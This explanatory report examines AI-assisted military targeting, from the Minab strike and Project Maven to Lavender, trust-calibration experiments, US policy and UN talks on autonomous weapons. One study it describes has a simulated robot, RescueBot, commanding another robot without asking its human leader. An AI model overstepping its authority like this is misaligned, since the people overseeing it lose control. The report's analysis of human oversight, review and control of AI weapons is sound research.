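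Analysts normally assess the damage from a strike in three stages, and in the third they study all the relevant images and intelligence to work out what happened. Cohen reports that they completed the first two stages for the Minab strike within a week, but that commanders had still not ordered the third by early July. A US official told Cohen that a separate investigation by someone outside CENTCOM had replaced it. Cohen's other sources said that both could have gone ahead, and that CENTCOM had restricted access to interviews with those involved. If so, commanders still striking Iran may have missed information that could have helped them avoid a similar mistake.

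CENTCOM received the investigator's findings in April. The official said it then needed more time because the failures went back years and involved many layers of the military. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to delay publication until after the November midterm elections. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a date.

The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. In July, President Trump told Fox News that old intelligence or an American mistake might have led to the strike, but he doubted there could ever be a conclusive report.

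### Changes to Maven and to target review

CENTCOM changed its procedures without waiting for the report. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Planners also use more public information about civilian activity near a target and follow stricter procedures for updating target information before approving a strike.

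These changes address how the Minab error survived for so long. A comparison with public maps might have revealed the school, and some targeting experts had told the Los Angeles Times that they recommended such a check. But Maven still cannot correct the military's main intelligence databases. If an analyst discovers through Maven that a building has become a school, someone must correct the official entry separately, or other planners may use the old one.

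Flags can also be mostly false, like alarms at an airport. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 planned targets have become civilian buildings, and the software flags 9 of them along with 100 genuine military targets. Only about 8 percent of its flags would be correct, so analysts would get used to dismissing them. But if each flag took an hour to investigate, a team of 20 could still check all 109 within six hours. A commander who wanted to attack sooner could leave the flagged targets for the next day.

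Such flags do little good if a commander can ignore them without giving a reason. Commanders reportedly ignored the warnings in the databases before Minab, and it is unclear from the published descriptions of the changes whether Maven now blocks a flagged target until someone resolves the problem. Hudson also criticises the lack of any rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to control AI-assisted decisions.

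### A vehicle near Barisha

At Minab, the military had wrong information about a building. In an earlier case in Syria, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people apparently misjudged who was in it.

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat was in a vehicle with two friends, on his way home from work at an olive press. Most American surveillance was pointed at the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's image recognition detected the vehicle after human observers had missed it, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the attack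 became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

Maven had detected a real vehicle, which is a success by the usual measure of a detector. Without the software, the three men inside might have driven past unnoticed. But detecting a vehicle does not show whether the people in it are fighters, farm workers or both.

A detector that finds more vehicles gives a commander more chances to stop an enemy, but also more chances to mistake civilians for enemies. In a raid, the commander may have only seconds to tell them apart, and nobody may have seen where the vehicle came from. Better detection makes such an attack safer only if the commander also gets better evidence about who is inside the vehicle, or holds fire when that evidence is missing.

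### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Maven reached an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi's investigation, which The Intercept also published as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), concludes that civilian harm increased after Maven arrived. It finds no evidence for the claim that the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

The timing makes it hard to say what caused the increase. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. US Africa Command also counted more strikes each year, with 35 in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. More strikes under looser rules would probably have killed more civilians even without AI.

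Dividing deaths by the number of strikes helps only a little, because the result doesn't separate the effect of a new targeting system from the effect of looser rules for strikes. Suppose that 35 strikes killed 7 civilians in the year before a military adopted the system and loosened its rules, and 63 strikes killed 14 in a later year. Deaths doubled, but deaths per strike rose only from 0.20 to 0.22. If the looser rules alone would have raised the rate to 0.30, the system prevented about a quarter of the deaths that would have occurred without it. If the rules made no difference, the system may have made strikes slightly more dangerous.

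Deaths per strike can also understate harm. If Maven helped the military find more targets and so carry out more strikes, some of the additional deaths resulted from Maven, even if each strike was as careful as before. The number of recorded deaths also depends on who is counting. A monitoring group that gains better access to witnesses will find more victims from the same number of strikes.

A better comparison would be between strikes with and without Maven in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets. Researchers cannot make it because the number of strikes that used Maven's algorithms remains classified. The military rarely discloses even whether an individual attack used such tools. According to Airwars, it first did so publicly in 2024, when CENTCOM's chief technology officer said that machine learning had helped to identify targets in Iraq and Syria. Those strikes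 reportedly killed up to three civilians, and the Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty.

The Somalia investigation therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its headline suggests. It gives good reason to doubt claims that Maven made strikes there safer, because a large benefit should have been easier to find, but it does not show that Maven caused the increase in deaths. It also concerns an early version of the software, used in a country where operations were, according to the project's integration lead, "more of a free-for-all" than in Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan.

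### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The dispute over Israel's Lavender system is about how people reviewed the names it produced. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call* published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender rated people by how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, and sources said the main check was whether the person was male. They said the army knew that about 10 percent of the names were wrong.

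The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal requirements. Kahn and colleagues also doubt that the review times were so short.

Both sides could be partly right. The officers may have accurately described what they did in the first weeks of the war, while others followed stricter procedures. The twenty seconds might also have covered only one step in a longer process. Still, the number is not implausible, since at that pace one person could go through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days.

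The evidence the officer checked matters more than the time spent checking it. Suppose that 10 of 100 names are wrong, and that 2 of those 10 are women. An officer who rejects only the women leaves 8 wrong names among 98, so the error rate falls from 10 percent to about 8 percent. Spending ten minutes confirming that each person was male would not lower it further. To catch the other eight, the officer would need separate evidence about what each man had been doing. Reviewers of the Minab site normally had a day or more, but this was not enough because nothing prompted them to compare the old record with a recent image.

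Records from the software could settle much of this dispute. They might show how long each officer had a file open, what evidence they looked at and how many names they rejected. A rejection rate well below the known error rate would be strong evidence that the review was a formality, whether it took 20 seconds or an hour. The Israeli military has not published such records.

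## Designs and training meant to match trust to reliability

An officer who reviews machine recommendations needs a way to tell the good ones from the bad. Designers have tried to help by improving displays and alarms, and armies have tried training. Many studies of these remedies measure only whether people trust the machine more afterwards, so they don't show whether people trust it when it is right.

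Suppose a machine makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and its operator accepts three-quarters of each kind. A more likeable machine might raise that to 90 percent, so the operator would accept 72 right recommendations instead of 60, but also 18 wrong ones instead of 15. A better display might let the operator accept the same 72 right ones and only 5 wrong ones. Researchers have to count the right and wrong recommendations accepted separately to tell these outcomes apart.

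### Showing the reasoning

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed an influential model of what a machine should show its operator. They based it on situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. At the first level, the operator sees the machine's intended action, such as sending a convoy down a side street. At the second level, the operator also sees the reason for it, such as fog on the main road. The third level adds what the machine's software predicts, including how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain that estimate is.

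In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues tested the second level at the US Army Research Laboratory. Their software, RoboLeader, manages a team of robots for one person. Sixty participants, mostly of student age, each guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated town while watching for threats and answering messages from their command. RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, six of which the participants should have rejected. A third of the participants saw only the suggestion, a third also saw the reason for it, and the rest saw the suggestion, the reason and the age of the information behind it.

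| RoboLeader's messages | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | Trust score (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 58.6 |
| With the reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 54.4 |
| With the reason and its age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 61.6 |

When RoboLeader gave reasons for its suggestions, participants accepted about two-thirds fewer wrong ones, with hardly any increase in rejections of good ones. Calculated from these averages, d′, a measure of how well people tell good suggestions from bad, rose from about 1.4 to 2.2, so participants had not just become more sceptical. They could check the reasons against other information. If RoboLeader suggested a detour because of fog, and command had just reported that the fog had cleared, they could see that the detour was unnecessary.

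Adding the age of the information undid much of the benefit, and d′ fell back to about 1.7. Wright and colleagues think the extra detail was ambiguous. Someone who learns that a report is four hours old still doesn't know whether it is wrong. The age would probably help more if it came with a rule, such as asking command to confirm any report older than an hour.

In a second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route. Giving reasons for suggestions then had little effect on how often people accepted wrong ones, probably because they could judge more of the situation for themselves. Showing the age of the information again seemed to make people less careful.

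Participants who were given no reasons may have been less complacent than the first experiment suggests. The researchers had told them that each detour was at least as safe as the original route, so a participant who knew nothing else could sensibly accept a needless detour as a precaution. Accepting a wrong recommendation to fire a missile can't be justified that way.

The most useful warning for designers is that trust scores were lowest in the group that made the best decisions, although the difference in trust between that group and the group given no reasons could be due to chance. A designer who went by trust alone would have chosen the messages that included the age of the information, but people who saw those messages accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as people who saw only the reason.

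### Showing the evidence

A display can also let people examine the evidence for themselves. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Kumar Akash, Neera Jain and colleagues at Purdue University describe a building-search game in which a robot scouted each building and recommended light or heavy armour. They adapted the game from earlier work by Ning Wang, David Pynadath and Susan Hill, whose simulated robot explained its recommendations. The Purdue team reports that only the robot's reliability affected trust in those earlier studies, but that questionnaires may be a poor way to measure trust.

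Half of the buildings in the Purdue game held gunmen. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, and a player who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds. The robot's advice was right 70 percent of the time, though players did not know this. In one mission they saw only the robot's finding and recommendation. Another mission added a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensor had registered, and a third added seven thermal images from inside the building to the bar.

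Without the images or the bar, players would have done best to ignore the robot. When it recommended light armour, there was still a 30 percent chance of gunmen, so light armour cost an average of

3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds

against 7 for heavy armour. Wearing heavy armour every time was therefore quicker than following the advice. A player who could read the images perfectly would have needed only 5 seconds per building on average.

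Akash and colleagues used the choices of 196 players to model how trust changes. In three of the four situations they modelled, players were most likely to go from high to low trust when they had the images. The researchers consider this an improvement because the images helped players reject faulty advice. But more information often increased players' workload.

The researchers therefore wrote software that changes the display during the mission. It estimates a player's trust from whether the player agrees with the robot, and workload from how long the player takes to answer. They tested three versions against a decision aid that did not adapt, and concluded that adjusting the display this way can optimise the team's performance.

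One weakness of the model is that "trust" means almost the same thing as agreement. A player with high trust agrees with the robot 98 percent of the time, and one with low trust disagrees more than 99 percent of the time. The software therefore cannot distinguish a player who distrusts the robot from one who generally trusts it but has just seen a gunman in an image.

The goal that designers give such software also affects what it displays. Akash and colleagues rewarded theirs for correct, quick decisions. If they had rewarded it for trust, it would sometimes have hidden the images, because in some situations the barest display was best at keeping trust high. An army could avoid this by letting soldiers open the images whenever they want.

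### Alarms that state a likelihood

When the evidence is too complicated to show, a detector can at least use graded alarms to indicate how likely a threat is. These should reduce the cry-wolf effect, since a few false weak alarms need not make people doubt a strong one. But they may encourage people to dismiss weak alarms that are true.

The imaginary baggage detector from earlier flags 9 of the 10 threats in 10,000 bags, along with about 500 harmless bags. Suppose it now shows a red alarm for the bags with the highest scores and an amber alarm for the other flagged bags.

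| Alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Chance of a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.3 | about 10 | 30% |
| Amber | 4.7 | about 490 | 1% |

An officer who takes red alarms seriously and doubts amber ones has well-calibrated trust, but will miss more than half of the threats the machine found if they let the amber bags through. The officer's decision should therefore also depend on how bad a miss would be. The airport could use the grades to decide how to check a bag, for example by opening every red one and testing amber ones for traces of explosive before deciding whether to open them.

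Designers must also decide which reliability figure to show, since an officer who knows only a detector's overall accuracy could easily expect most of its alarms to be true. In *Not all information is equal* (2020), cited in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), Du, Huang and Yang studied how different kinds of likelihood information affect trust, compliance, reliance and performance.

The chance that an alarm is true is the most direct guide for someone who has to respond to it. But that chance changes with the base rate of real threats, so a figure that is correct at one checkpoint or on one road may be badly wrong at the next.

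### Tone, apologies and promises

Some designers have instead changed how a robot communicates. Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues (2022), in *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming*, studied this with 32 people in a simulated cordon-and-search mission, in which soldiers seal off an area and search it. A robot searched a building while the participant watched the street outside and identified passers-by. Its messages were either directive (dominant and precise) or nondirective (friendly and tactful).

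The participants' performance depended more on how busy they were than on the robot's style. Style had some effect on response times and workload, possibly because the two styles gave participants different feedback. The report also describes an earlier study in which Chinese participants were more likely to accept a robot's suggestions when its style was indirect, and German participants were less likely to. A change of style can therefore affect how much advice people accept without improving the advice.

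Apologies and promises after a mistake have the same limitation. A review cited by Webb and Hunt found that apologies work better soon after the mistake and explanations work less well when the mistake was severe. Promises had inconsistent effects, and no method was clearly best.

A robot could back up a promise by giving up some of its independence. Kroon (2025) tested this in *Put Words into Action*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, with 30 people in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. Each participant led two robots and had the final say over the actions of one of them, HelperBot. After about four minutes, the other robot, RescueBot, ordered HelperBot to assist it without asking the participant.

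RescueBot then promised to do better. For half of the participants, it also switched to a less independent mode and offered a button that stopped it from calling on HelperBot. Nine of these 15 people used the button.

| RescueBot's response | Trust before its mistake | Just after the mistake | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | 66.3 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Promise and less independence | 63.8 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

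Trust kept falling in both groups after the promise, and the difference in how far it fell could easily be due to chance. Kroon suggests that the button may have reminded people of what RescueBot had done. The study had no group without a promise, so it can't show whether trust would have fallen further without one. The simulation also slowed down roughly tenfold during the mission, and several participants complained that the robots were slow or hard to follow, so some of the lost trust may have had nothing to do with RescueBot's mistake.

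Even a successful attempt to restore trust in a robot would help only if the robot deserved that trust. If the robot's camera has failed and nobody has replaced it, a convincing apology makes the team less safe.

### Enough trust for the job

Webb and Hunt argue that teams should aim for enough trust to do the task, instead of always trying to restore lost trust. In their scheme, a team can build trust, reduce it when a robot is no longer suited to the task, or reduce the amount of trust it needs by giving a person more control. A slow rover mapping an empty building might work alone, but a person should take over an unreliable drone flying near civilians. They want teams to agree before the mission on what will trigger such a change.

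Matching a team's trust to a robot's reliability is more sensible than treating every loss of trust as damage, but it requires measuring trust and reliability separately. Suppose a mission needs a robot that is right 90 percent of the time, and the robot is right only 60 percent of the time. Raising the team's trust to the level the mission demands would be a mistake. The team should give the robot an easier task or take control, but it will not know to do so unless it has measured the robot's reliability.

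Trust is hard to measure during a mission. Webb, Hunt and colleagues tracked the movements of 22 people, who each worked with two robots in a large test area. Changes in trust correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most. A commander might use this signal to notice that trust is slipping, but it cannot show whether the loss of trust is justified, as it may well be after a communications failure.

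### Judging before seeing the advice

An operator who sees the machine's recommendation first may never form an independent opinion. Software could therefore prompt the operator to enter a judgement before it shows the recommendation. This would give the team a second opinion and a record of every disagreement.

Suppose a person is right 70 percent of the time and a machine 90 percent, there are only two possible answers, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 34 out of 100 cases. The machine will make 10 errors, 7 of them in the cases where they disagree. A team that thoroughly investigates every disagreement can catch those 7, whereas an operator who accepts every machine answer catches none. This requires 34 investigations, plus the time for the person to judge every case unaided.

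The method fails if both judgements rest on the same bad information, such as the old database entry for the school in Minab. The first judgement has to draw on a different source, such as a recent image.

Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the most effective designs against automation bias make people engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. But their own experiment does not test whether judging first helps, because every participant did so. Participants in the drone experiment also judged first, and most still switched to the robot's answer when it differed from their own. Asking people to judge first is most useful if the team responds to a disagreement by doing more than inviting them to change their minds.

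Teams can also rely too much on automation. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* describes flight crews who received incorrect automated cues. They followed wrong cues more often than crews with a paper checklist did, and talked less with one another before deciding. A commander could counter this by having two analysts record their views separately before either sees the machine's answer.

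### Practising with a machine that fails

People can also learn to recognise a machine's mistakes by practising with examples of them. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado in 2003 had trained to recognise threats but not false alarms. Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulation suggests that people keep checking a machine when they have seen its performance vary, but the experiment did not test whether they would still check after moving to steadier equipment.

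An exercise with only wrong recommendations would teach trainees to reject everything. Exercises should also include correct recommendations that look wrong, so that trainees have to find out which ones are right. In Patriot training, for example, an instructor could mix descending friendly aircraft with real missiles. Trainees could then practise checking a separate source, such as another battery's radar, and see whether they had been right.

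Instructors face a trade-off in deciding how often the machine should fail during training. If it is wrong once in 200 cases, trainees might not see an error all day. If it is wrong one time in five, they get plenty of practice with errors but may come away trusting the machine far too little. One solution is to make errors frequent in exercises but tell trainees accurately how often the machine fails in the field. Webb and Hunt recommend telling a team before a mission how a robot makes its decisions and where it may fail, but they leave open whether this works best hours, days or weeks ahead.

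### What West Point can show about training

The best-known evidence for training is that West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as young civilians. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) attributes this to training. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, was more careful. He told Defense One that the results suggest training "could be effective" and that the cadets' training was probably not typical of the military.

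Kahn and colleagues did not set out to isolate the effect of training. They did not test cadets before and after a course, or compare them with cadets who had not had the training. The cadets and civilians also differed in year, nationality and skill at recognising aircraft, and 72 percent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 percent of the civilians. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject. People who choose a military academy may also have been more careful before any training.

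The cadets did better than the civilians even though they trusted AI slightly more on average, scoring 0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were also more excited about AI and more worried about its dangers. On balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians agreed. If training produced this combination, it taught the cadets to be selective, which a course that simply encouraged or discouraged trust would not do.

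West Point could test this by teaching a course on AI errors to a randomly chosen half of a class one term before the rest. If researchers tested everyone before the course and again before the other half took it, any difference in improvement between the two groups would probably be due to the training. The researchers would need to record both how often cadets accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice. A third test some months later, with a machine that is nearly always right, would show whether the cadets still noticed when it was wrong.

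## What law and policy require of the human

The laws of war require people who plan or approve an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. They don't set how long an officer must spend reviewing a machine's recommendation or which evidence to look at. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't define "appropriate", and international talks have not produced a binding standard.

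### What a person must know before an attack

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out three main duties for people who plan or decide on attacks. The US has not ratified the protocol but accepts the basic duties as binding. These duties would apply, for example, to an officer deciding whether to attack a building that software has identified as a weapons store.

| Duty | What it requires | What the officer needs to know |
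|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only fighters and military objectives | How people use the building now, and where the software's label came from |
| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage | Who is likely to be in or near the building when the weapon hits, and what destroying it would achieve |
| Precaution | Do everything feasible to verify the target and limit harm to civilians, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful | What other evidence is available, whether another weapon or time would do less harm, and whether anything has changed |

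Image recognition helps mostly with distinction, and only with part of it. Software can also estimate how many people are in a building, but a person still has to decide whether civilian deaths would be excessive relative to the military advantage, because the law sets no ratio between the two.

A system's average accuracy does not determine whether a particular attack is lawful. If the software is right about 90 buildings in 100, the officer still has to consider whether this building could be one of the other ten. If a further check could resolve that question and there is time for it, the duty of precaution requires the officer to make it. Under the protocol, an attacker who still doubts whether a school or house is being used for military purposes must presume that it is not.

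How much checking is feasible depends on the circumstances. A crew with one minute to stop a missile can check much less than planners with a day to spare. Better software can make the duty more demanding because it makes more checks feasible. If planners can compare an old satellite image with a new one in minutes, they have a weaker excuse for trusting an old record, as planners apparently did at Minab. A mistake is not automatically a breach, however, because the law judges people on what they knew or should have found out at the time.

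### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version and was still in force in mid-2026. Its central rule is that a weapon's design must let its commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The directive does not require a person to approve every engagement. It distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, from autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets themselves once someone has activated them. A missile sent after a particular formation of four tanks is semi-autonomous. If the operator instead sends it to find any tank of a certain model in a valley, it is autonomous, because the operator has chosen a type of target and not specific tanks.

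The directive permits both. In the second case, people exercise judgement in advance by choosing the valley, the time limit and the type of target. If the weapon cannot keep to their intentions, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop, and "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons with a human on the loop. But the directive's definition of autonomous weapons also covers unsupervised ones.

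The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets the rule more strictly, as requiring that people be able to understand, intervene in and override a system. The text partly supports this. Operators must have clear procedures for turning functions on and off, and the Pentagon's AI principles call for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. But only operator-supervised weapons must, by definition, let a person stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

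Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as these systems target equipment and not people. A missile-defence system in automatic mode seems to qualify for this second exemption. Some of the weapons that leave operators the least time to think are therefore exempt from senior review, although the rule on human judgement still applies to them.

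The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgement suits every case. That is reasonable, since nobody could approve each shot fired at a salvo of missiles, while planners can often spend hours deciding whether to strike a building. But Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the term as ambiguous as it was in 2012. The directive offers no test for when the level of judgement is too low. It requires realistic testing, understandable displays and trained operators, but it doesn't mention automation bias or require anyone to measure how often operators catch a machine's mistakes.

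Its safeguards also concentrate on "unintended engagements", mainly attacks on people or objects the operator did not mean to target. If an officer selects the wrong building because of an outdated record and the missile hits that building, the weapon has worked as intended.

### Software that only recommends targets

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, unexploded ordnance and systems that are not weapon systems. It therefore doesn't cover bomb disposal robots or unarmed scouting drones, but it does cover remote-controlled vehicles with machine guns.

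The directive is harder to apply to targeting software. Its list of semi-autonomous weapon functions includes pointing out potential targets to operators and ranking selected ones. Software that does this as part of a weapon system must meet the rule on human judgement. A separate platform such as Maven may fall outside the directive, depending on how the Pentagon applies its definition of a weapon system, which is in another document. Either way, software that only recommends targets does not need the senior review, because it is at most semi-autonomous.

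The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the US launched in 2023 and dozens of countries have endorsed, is broader than the directive because it covers decision aids as well as weapons. It also says that states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. This comes closer to addressing the problem of an officer who accepts bad advice, but the declaration is not legally binding and sets no standard for the training.

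### Anthropic, the Pentagon and Congress

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic publicly disputed whether a supplier could set its own limits on military use of its AI. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and argued that a company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current AI was not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged this in court.

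The second exception mattered because neither the laws of war nor the directive bans autonomous weapons as such, so "any lawful purpose" could include them. The Pentagon had a fair point that elected governments, not companies, should normally set military policy, but so did Anthropic, since a developer may know better than its customer where a model fails. Neither position addressed software that recommends targets for a person to approve, so even under Anthropic's exception, an officer could have approved Claude's suggestions without checking them.

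Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough. According to Oliverio, critics at the hearing also warned that AI targeting may move too fast for people to authenticate it. If 20 reviewers working eight-hour shifts shared 1,000 proposed targets a day, they would have less than ten minutes for each. The directive would still count the weapons as semi-autonomous as long as operators kept control over the decision to select targets, but it doesn't say how much time that control requires.

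Congress may turn the Pentagon's phrase into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill in June that would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive only requires designs that *allow* people to exercise it, so the bill would demand more in practice. The word "appropriate" would be just as vague in a statute, but Pentagon leaders could not revise the requirement by themselves as they can a directive.

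### The international talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons. Decisions need consensus, so any of the treaty's 128 member countries can block one. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts negotiated possible elements of an agreement.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025 draft) calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Under the draft, a human should assess the legal obligations, and states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, and people should be able to deactivate it in time. The draft also calls on states to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

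That clause is narrow because the draft covers only weapons that identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The clause would apply to a commander who trusts such a weapon too much when deciding where to release it, but not to an officer who approves targets from a list, although most research on automation bias is about people in that position.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the laws of war, wants a binding treaty with stricter limits. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a weapon may not recognise that someone is wounded or surrendering. It would also allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The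 paper gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers. An autonomous weapon sent after the bus might hit it once it has returned to civilian use and is no longer a lawful target, whereas a tank is much less likely to become civilian.

However, the ICRC's delegate told the experts' last session, which began on 31 August, that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The ICRC does not insist that somebody constantly steer or supervise the weapon.

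Delegates at that session disagreed about how continuous human control should be. Ireland had proposed that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this was impossible in air defence, where threats may arrive within seconds. Israel supported changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", because the older wording could imply ongoing human control. Bangladesh worried that allowing "indirect" control could make people's involvement merely procedural. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch wanted "human" to apply to both "judgment" and "control".

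The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The chair's summary, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, describes a requirement for control and human judgement. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions and fundamental changes, so the December draft is not a reliable guide to the final wording, including on automation bias. Türkiye said it understood the text to create no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript.

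In November, member countries agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord, with a deadline of 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they did not commit to binding rules, although seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on them. Activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the US for blocking stronger language. Russia had told a preparatory meeting in September that existing law was enough and that states should choose their own methods of control.

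### What would count as a breach

Campaigners usually ask for "meaningful human control", while the US prefers "appropriate human judgment". Neither phrase has an agreed definition. Meaningful human control generally means that a person understands the situation well enough, and has enough time and power, to decide about an attack and limit its effects. The US standard gives the commander more discretion and can be met largely by decisions made before the weapon starts searching for targets. The table applies this reading of meaningful human control and the directive's version of appropriate human judgment to four imaginary cases.

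| Case | Meaningful human control | Appropriate human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| An officer approves every strike without opening the files | Probably a breach, because the approval adds nothing | The weapon may comply if its design allowed proper judgement, but the officer probably breaches the directive's separate duty to take care |
| A ship's defences shoot down missiles too fast for the crew to approve each shot | Probably no breach if the crew set tight limits and can switch the system off | Probably no breach |
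| A drone spends a month searching a city for people who match a profile | Almost certainly a breach, because nobody can foresee whom it will attack | Not automatically a breach, but the drone would need senior approval and a legal review |
| An officer examines a target carefully, but every available record is out of date | Unclear, because the officer controls the weapon but does not know the facts | Probably no breach |

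The largest difference is in the third case. In a *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for a ban on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control, and said the exact term mattered less than the ban. The directive has no such category. It requires senior officials to decide whether the design and training for most autonomous weapons allow enough judgement.

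Breaching either standard would also have limited legal consequences at present, because no weapons treaty requires meaningful human control and the directive is an internal policy. A court would have to decide whether the people involved broke the laws of war. In the first case, the officer could have failed to take feasible precautions even though the weapon complied with the directive. Proving that failure would require records of what the officer opened and when. According to the ICRC, the experts' July draft required autonomous weapons to be traceable, but the draft did not address software that leaves the final decision to an officer.

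## The safety case for keeping humans in the loop

Laws and military policies call for human judgement partly because people expect it to make automated systems safer. In fields such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers have to justify such expectations with a safety case. The same method can help to show whether a human reviewer actually prevents harm or only appears to.

### How a safety case works

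ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's safety guidance, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in particular conditions. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe its usual parts: a claim that is either true or false, evidence made up of facts such as test results, and an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim.

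For example, an airport might claim in its safety case that its luggage detector flags at least 80 percent of bombs of a certain kind. The evidence might be a test in which the detector flagged 180 of 200 such bombs, and the argument might be that the test bags resembled real ones. The case also depends on assumptions, for example that nobody has raised the alarm threshold since the test.

A claim that a human reviewer makes a system safer needs a point of comparison. For software that recommends targets, one such claim is that planned strikes cause less unjustified harm when an officer reviews each recommendation than when the recommendations are followed without review. Four arguments could support this claim.

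| Argument | Evidence that would support it | Assumption that may be false |
|---|---|---|
| People and machines make different mistakes | Officers catch most of the software's errors in tests | Officers have information that the software lacked |
| People can use context that sensors miss | Officers have rejected targets because of facts outside the file | Someone knows the context and tells the officer |
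| People can stop or delay an attack | Records of strikes that officers refused or postponed | There is time to wait, and commanders accept refusals |
| People can answer for the decision | Records of what each officer knew and decided | The officer had real control |

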